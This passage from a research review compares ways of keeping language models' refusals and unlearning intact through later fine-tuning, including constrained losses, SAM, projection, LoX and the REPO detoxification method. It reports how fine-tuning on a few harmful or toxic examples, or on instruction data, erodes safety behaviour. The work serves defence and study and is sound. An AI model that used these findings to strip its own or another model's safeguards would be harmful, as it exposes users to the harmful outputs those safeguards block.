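After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, against 88.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The loss lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tested the method again on 25 combinations of model and benchmark. The method's average harmful score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.089, compared with 0.629 for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which strengthens the constraint when the training data looks risky, averaged 0.065.

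SAM itself is less effective at preserving refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) used adaptive SAM, which accounts for the scale of the weights, while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. With 100 examples, it substantially reduced the decline in refusals. With 5,000, attack success stayed high, as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, and MMLU accuracy fell. This form of SAM flattens the training loss on the new task, so it doesn't directly protect refusals.

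Projection addresses the conflict between learning a new task and keeping refusal behaviour. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds a few directions in the weights that matter for safety and removes the part of each update that would reduce safety along them. For example, if increasing the first coordinate makes the model safer, an update of $(-3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. On three models fine-tuned on harmful, mathematical or programming data, attack success quickly fell to near zero and stayed there over many passes through the data.

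None of this helps once the weights are public, because a user can simply choose the ordinary loss. *LoX* (2025) works before release and needs no training. It takes the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to the raw model and exaggerates its main directions:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W).$$

$\text{Proj}_k$ keeps the $k$ strongest directions, with $k$ just large enough to reproduce the aligned model's refusals. Suppose safety training moved the weights by 1 in such a direction and later fine-tuning moves them back by 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the net movement is 0.9 instead of 0.4. The idea relies on distance rather than flatness. Wang and colleagues leave using ILU for safety training to future work.

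### Erasing toxicity

Removing toxic language falls between the two goals. Toxicity is a way of writing, like a refusal, but a developer can also try to erase the internal features that produce it. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, do this with a method called REPO. Each training prompt has one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. A small extra network, the discriminator, reads the model's activations at each token and guesses which kind of continuation it comes from. The language model minimises

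$$\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{dom}},$$

where $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the discriminator's error, which the discriminator itself tries to reduce, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on non-toxic text have drifted from the original's. Training therefore makes toxic and non-toxic text look the same to the discriminator while holding normal writing in place.

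The relearning attack fine-tunes the model on ten toxic examples. The table shows average toxicity, from 0 to 1, on prompts like those used for unlearning. DPO is direct preference optimisation, and circuit breakers are another method that alters activations.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before attack | GPT-2 Medium, after | Gemma 2B, before attack | Gemma 2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.169 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
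| NPO | 0.143 | 0.202 | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.169 |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.253 | 0.206 | 0.329 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.438 | 0.160 | 0.161 |

The original models have toxicity scores of 0.281 and 0.208. REPO has the lowest toxicity on both models after the attack, but the attack undoes about a third of its improvement on GPT-2, compared with 43 per cent for NPO, so the abstract's claim that REPO stops relearning attacks is too strong. On Gemma, toxicity rises by 0.025 with REPO and 0.008 with NPO, but NPO had left that model more toxic than the original, so there was no improvement to undo.

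Two of the attacked models end up much more toxic than the original, so the ten examples must have taught them toxicity beyond what they started with. A few toxic sentences are enough to demonstrate the whole behaviour an attacker wants, whereas a few virology passages cover only a little of the subject. Removing the features that originally produced toxicity can't prevent fine-tuning from teaching it again.

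Fine-tuning on 1,000 non-toxic continuations raised toxicity only slightly, from 0.116 to 0.119 for REPO on GPT-2 and from 0.143 to 0.148 for NPO. Non-toxic text may itself discourage toxicity, so this isn't a neutral test. The models are also small, and Sepahvand and colleagues don't include SAM or ILU among their baselines.

### Different data does the damage

Refusal and unlearning differ most clearly in which harmless data undoes them. In Wang and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on film reviews restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had hidden, but in the Booster experiments it left the harmful score at 1.3. Fine-tuning on GSM8K restored more Harry Potter knowledge than any other task, but in Qi and colleagues' test it raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 1.5 to 3.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on summarising conversations raised that rate to 23.4 per cent,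 and fine-tuning on writing database queries raised it to 15.4 per cent.

Answer length can't explain this, because GSM8K answers are long too. The result also depends on the model, as a Gemma model with 7 billion weights stayed below 3 per cent after all three tasks. The contrast with unlearning plausibly arises because refusal depends on recognising a harmful request, and training a model to label film reviews doesn't push it to treat such requests differently. Instruction data, however, trains it to begin answering whatever the user asks.

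If that is right, a defence can work against one kind of data and fail against another, and most tests so far have covered only one kind. Researchers have tested ILU on labelling tasks and mathematics, which do little harm to refusals, but not on the instruction data that weakens them most. A developer could test both in one experiment by taking a chat model that refuses harmful requests, unlearning its hazardous biology knowledge with and without ILU, fine-tuning the resulting models separately on film reviews and on Alpaca, and measuring refusals and biology knowledge after each run.
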